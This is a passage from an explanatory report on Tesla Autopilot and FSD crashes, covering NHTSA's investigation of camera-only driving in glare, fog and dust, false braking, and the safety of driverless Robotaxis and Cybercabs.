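| Handan | Lidar or imaging radar | Possibly, but no log is public |
| Williston | Lidar, or imaging radar that measured the trailer's height | Probably less severe, perhaps avoided |
| Culver City | Lidar or imaging radar, after the cut-out | Probably avoided |
| Mountain View | Lidar | Probably less severe, perhaps avoided |
| Tomei Expressway | Lidar | Probably avoided |
| Delray Beach | Lidar | Probably less severe, perhaps avoided |
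| Key Largo | None | No, because the car had already detected the obstacle |
| Gardena | None | Unlikely |
| Cloverdale | Lidar or imaging radar | Possibly, but too little is public |

Culver City and the Tomei Expressway are the clearest cases, because the cars were moving slowly and had room to stop. At Culver City, the vehicle in front would have blocked a lidar's view of the fire truck until that vehicle moved out of the lane. The lidar would then have had about two seconds to measure the fire truck before TACC needed to brake. The Dongchedi results suggest that recent camera software might have prevented both crashes.

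The trailers left less time to react. Lidar could have helped by measuring sideways motion, which Doppler radar hardly detects. At Delray Beach, the truck moved half a metre every tenth of a second, several times a lidar's likely error, so software could have predicted its path while it was still pulling out of the driveway. The forward camera also recorded that movement, and better software might have made the same prediction from the video.

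At Mountain View, lidar would have measured the crash cushion, but the car had little time to brake for it. A detailed lane map could have helped keep the car out of the gore by showing that the space between the white lines was not a lane. Karpathy rejected maps of this kind as impossible to maintain.

Lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light like the one the Tesla ran at Gardena. The car had the sensor it most needed, a camera, but it lacked software that would stop for the light.

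## Do Teslas that use only cameras still miss obstacles?

Teslas that use only cameras do still miss obstacles. In July 2023 a Model Y from a generation that Tesla built without radar drove into the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, much as the radar-equipped cars had done in Florida. The largest federal inquiry into the camera-only system's vision, however, concerns how it handles poor visibility. In nine known crashes, Full Self-Driving (FSD) was driving in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA suspects that the software did not detect how poor the cameras' view was, or warned the driver too late.

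### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the inquiry, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four such crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, lists two of the four as collisions between a Model 3 and another passenger car, at Nipton, California, in January 2024 and at Red Mills, Virginia, that March.

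On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the opening document of this stage, covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes. The number of deaths was still one. Investigators also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

By Tesla's count, owners had used the system for more than 6.5 billion miles, so nine crashes is a very low rate, about one per 720 million miles. But most of those miles were presumably in good visibility, and Tesla has not published how many were in fog or glare. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

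NHTSA has narrowed its description of the suspected defect. In 2024 it described a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, and by 2026 it described a failure to detect that the system was impaired and to warn the driver. If the investigation leads to a recall, Tesla could probably comply by improving the warnings, even if the system detected obstacles no better in glare.

### The death near Rimrock, Arizona

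The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, about 100 miles north of Phoenix, just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023. (NHTSA dates it to the 28th, perhaps because it was already past midnight in Greenwich.) According to the Arizona Department of Public Safety, in an Associated Press story carried by KQED, two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A 2021 Model Y running FSD then hit the 4Runner and one of the people who had got out, a 71-year-old woman from Mesa, who died at the scene.

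The sun was about to set, and the department said it had been in the Tesla driver's eyes. Police did not charge him. Glare had also contributed to the earlier collision between two human-driven cars.

The car at Rimrock hit someone who had stopped to help after an accident, as a Tesla did on the Tomei Expressway in 2018. The Tomei driver was asleep, but even an attentive driver at Rimrock might not have seen enough to avoid the crash.

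### How bad visibility defeats the cameras

Each camera pixel can record only so much light. Beyond that limit its reading stays the same however bright the scene becomes, so a car in front of a low sun can disappear into a uniform white patch. Some sunlight also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen, which hazes the rest of the image.

Fog and dust reduce contrast with distance. A common approximation is:

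apparent contrast = true contrast × e^(−3 × distance ÷ visibility)

Here "visibility" means the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. When visibility is 200 metres, an object keeps about 47% of its contrast at 50 metres and 22% at 100 metres. A car at 65 mph needs about 97 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, so the software has to detect the obstacle when most of its contrast is missing.

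A car can still be safe when its cameras can't see well if its software detects the problem and slows the car or alerts the driver. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to judge whether the cameras' view had deteriorated, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

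The table compares these crashes with the earlier ones, using the steps a car must complete before it brakes.

| Step | Autopilot crashes, 2016 to 2019 | FSD crashes in glare, fog or dust |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Mostly in good visibility, with a camera and radar | Cameras received a washed-out or low-contrast image, and FSD used no radar |
| Checking the sensors | No official finding of impaired sensors | Software did not recognise the impairment, or did so too late |
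| Detection and classification | Software did not register a trailer's side or registered a parked truck late | Software never detected the vehicle ahead in some crashes |
| Tracking | Inconsistent at Delray Beach | Software lost the vehicle ahead in others |
| Judging the threat and braking | Little or no braking, because software had registered no threat or had done so too late | Probably the same |
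| Driver as backup | An attentive driver could usually have seen the obstacle | The same glare or fog could also impair the driver's view |

The last row matters most for a system that relies on a driver's supervision. Suppose that in clear weather the software misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the driver misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000. But low sun can impair both at once, because the driver's eyes and the cameras depend on the same light. If it makes each of them miss half of all obstacles, both miss the same obstacle at least one time in four.

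A warning also has to come early. To stop in time at 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs it at least 3.4 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle. In fog that limits the driver's view to 60 metres, the car must be going slower than about 47 mph to stop within that distance, even if the software hands over control immediately, so the software must slow the car as well as alert the driver.

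Tesla began to improve the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the Rimrock crash and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

### The July letter and "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The fourth concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over earlier in the inquiry. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of driving by camera alone. The agency asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind the document, and for an explanation of how it related to any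 design changes.

The document is not public, and NHTSA did not give its date or describe its contents. The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar prevented crashes, at least in some situations. It does not establish that radar would have prevented these nine crashes, or that the Tesla managers who removed radar believed at the time that it prevented crashes. They defended the decision by arguing that radar had become a source of errors.

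Radar would probably have helped in only some of these situations. It works in glare, fog and dust, and the old radar was good at detecting a moving vehicle ahead. But at Rimrock the 4Runner had stopped, and the old software discarded most echoes from stationary objects, so the old system might not have saved the woman who died there.

Several other requests deal with what the driver knew. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any studies of the effect on safety. A driver watching the road, as Tesla wants, can easily miss a silent yellow message. Tesla's reasons are not public, but the company may have been trying to reduce needless alarms.

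NHTSA also listed fifteen public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the cars had. When a post claimed that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla had written that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed these statements would have had little reason to take over when visibility got worse. It is not known whether any of the nine drivers had read them, but NHTSA thought the drivers might not have realised that conditions had impaired the system or that they were responsible for stepping in.

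Tesla had until 12 August to answer. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on eight of the requests. NHTSA agreed the next day, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those answers to 23 September. The eight included the requests about the radar document, the details of each crash, Tesla's tests and the changes it had made to the system, so most of the important evidence was delayed. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published the answers or announced an outcome.

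### Tesla's evidence of improvement

Tesla's most direct answer to glare is a technique it calls direct photon counting. Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that the technique eliminates the degradation glare causes, according to a March 2026 NHTSA summary. The name suggests that the software reads raw measurements from each pixel instead of a processed image. This could help considerably, because ordinary image processing compresses very bright and very dark areas and discards detail. For example, a 12-bit sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, while a standard 8-bit image has 256.

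However, raw data can't recover light levels that the pixel never measured, and they don't remove fog, so "eliminates" is a strong claim. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had received the update, and in July it asked for the test results.

Tesla's notes for FSD version 13.2.1, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), also list "improved camera cleaning" and a halving of the delay between light reaching the camera and the car responding. According to the notes for version 14, in Tessie's *Version 2025.45.6*, camera visibility can make the driver monitoring more sensitive. It is sensible to demand more attention from the driver when the cameras are less reliable, but this works only if the software detects the poor visibility, and NHTSA suspects that it fails to do so.

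Version 15 reached members of Tesla's early-access programme in the United States in late November 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉海外推出FSD v15* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in handling safety-critical situations. The announcement, translated in 纯电星球News' *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026), also mentions better detection of animals, debris, potholes and standing water, and more natural speed control in bad weather. But Tesla does not define a safety-critical situation in the announcement or explain how it measured the improvement, and the version is too new for crash data.

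Tesla's broader safety data also favour FSD. The company reports lower collision rates with FSD, and it found that automatic emergency braking (AEB) activated 74% to 84% less often per mile than when people drove its cars manually with active safety features. Fewer emergencies would produce that result, but missed obstacles would also contribute, because a car doesn't brake for an obstacle it doesn't detect. The measure is good evidence that FSD drives more smoothly in ordinary conditions, but it is of little use for judging how FSD handles thick fog.

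Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities come closer to answering the question, because Tesla recorded the weather and time of day. It reports no safety-critical event in more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights, roundabouts and crossings. If those encounters were independent and typical, the true rate is probably below one in 77,000. But Tesla chose the features in advance, and those it names don't include a stopped car in low sun on a motorway. Tesla also reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision that it attributed to FSD. Even if the true rate were one such collision per 264,000 miles, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none over that distance.

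However, in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert (2026) reports a driver's account of a car running software version 14.3.7, then the latest, that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. One driver's account cannot show how common such failures are, but it suggests that the software can still occasionally fail to handle crossing traffic, which was the problem at Williston ten years earlier.

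### Braking when nothing is there

The same software can also brake when nothing is in the way. On the day it sent its July letter, NHTSA closed a separate 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed it because the demonstrated hazard was low. This counts in Tesla's favour, because false braking was the main complaint about its cars after it dropped radar, but it does not rule out that the cars sometimes braked for nothing.

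A needless stop can still be fatal, depending on where it happens. Popa describes the two deaths in October 2025 in which a Tesla with driver assistance on had stopped in a live freeway lane. On Interstate 4 in Florida, at about 9:25 p.m., one truck clipped the stationary car and pushed it into another truck. On Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m., a Ford F-350 pickup hit the back of the other car. Tesla redacted the explanations, so it is unknown whether the software braked for an imaginary obstacle, stopped because the driver had not responded to warnings, or stopped for some other reason. Both cars were 2020 Model 3s, which Tesla originally built with radar, so the crashes are doubtful evidence about Teslas that use only cameras.

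Detecting when a camera's view is degraded involves the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose the software checks the view once a minute, glare or fog is dangerous in one minute out of 10,000, and the software wrongly reports danger in 1% of the other minutes. In 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) of driving, the driver gets about 100 false alerts for one real one and will probably learn to ignore the alerts. If the car also slows down at each alert, every false alert adds a risk of a rear-end collision.

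In its July letter, NHTSA asked which updates since April 2023 had reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates had also changed how often the system missed real hazards. The rates of false braking and missed hazards, measured on the same software version, would be much better evidence than anything either side has published so far.

### A caution from Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Model 3 drove through the brick wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been on, and early news reports presented the crash as involving Autopilot. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) also included a reply from Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work. He said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 mph and kept pressing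 after the impact.

The NTSB agreed that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The system may have been on, as the driver said, but it was not controlling the speed, so the crash is not evidence that the cameras missed a house.

Tesla's early statement about the Katy crash was right, but its statements after the Mountain View crash left out that Autosteer had turned the car towards the barrier. Waiting for the car's data is therefore safer than trusting the first account from either the driver or the company.

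The same caution applies to deaths that journalists have found in Tesla's redacted reports to NHTSA. On 22 August 2026, a 2021 Model Y crossed the median of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, hit a tree and then struck an SUV head-on, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had marked driver assistance as "verified engaged", which the police account did not mention. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases. "Engaged" means that the system was on shortly before impact, but it doesn't show whether the car missed something, skidded, or responded to the driver pressing the pedal.

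### When no one can take over

Tesla now also runs cars in which no one is expected to correct such errors. Its Robotaxi service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using modified Model Ys with an employee on board to monitor them. By July 2026, it offered unsupervised rides in six cities and had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a trade report that relies on Tesla's account.

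Tesla began carrying paying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the cars as lacking permanently attached conventional controls, such as a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. A passenger who sees a stopped truck ahead can't brake or steer around it.

Detection has to be much better when no driver supervises the car. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 miles and a supervising driver corrects 99% of these errors. The supervised car then crashes once in 10 million miles. Without the driver, the same software crashes once in 100,000 miles, so it would have to make these errors 100 times less often to match its supervised record. The low collision rates that Tesla reports for supervised FSD therefore can't be assumed to hold for a Cybercab.

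In poor visibility, the supervised system can alert the driver that its cameras are impaired, but a driverless car has to slow down, find a safe place and stop without help. If it stops in a traffic lane, it becomes an obstacle. However, Tesla has more control over where these cars go and can keep them off the road in fog or late at night, which it could not do with its customers' cars.

The few publicly reported Robotaxi crashes include several collisions with fixed objects. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes Electrek's count of five newly reported crashes in Austin, which brought the total to 14. In one, the car hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight ahead. In two others, it reversed into a pole or tree at 1 mph and into a fixed object at 2 mph. The other two were a collision with a truck at 4 mph and one with a bus while the Tesla was stationary.

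Electrek estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash per 57,000 miles. It called this four times worse than human drivers, based on Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average American. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because people seldom report touching a pole at 1 mph and the Robotaxis drove in a city. But for most of these miles, a monitor was on board who could intervene. The 17 mph collision is the most relevant to missed obstacles, but without Tesla's description of it, outsiders can't tell whether the software failed to detect the object or misjudged its path.

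Unsupervised Teslas have driven too few miles to settle the question. Teslas driven manually with active safety features had one major collision per 2.0 million miles in 2025. At that rate, a fleet would average only about 0.2 major collisions in 380,000 miles, so having none over that distance would be unsurprising even if the cars were several times more dangerous.

NHTSA has so far looked mainly at aspects of these cars other than obstacle detection. On the day the Cybercab service began, it opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal safety standards. Tesla may have treated some of those standards as not applying to a car without a driver. Techdirt, a technology blog highly critical of Musk, contrasts this with Amazon's Zoox, which got an exemption before charging for rides in its driverless vehicle.

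*NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the agency was also reviewing a petition claiming that Robotaxis speed in active school zones, and that the fleet concerned is about 1,000 vehicles. Speeding is a separate problem from missing obstacles, but it leaves less room to stop when a car detects one late. A car doing 35 mph needs about three times the braking distance of a car doing 20, and a driverless car has no driver who could brake sooner.
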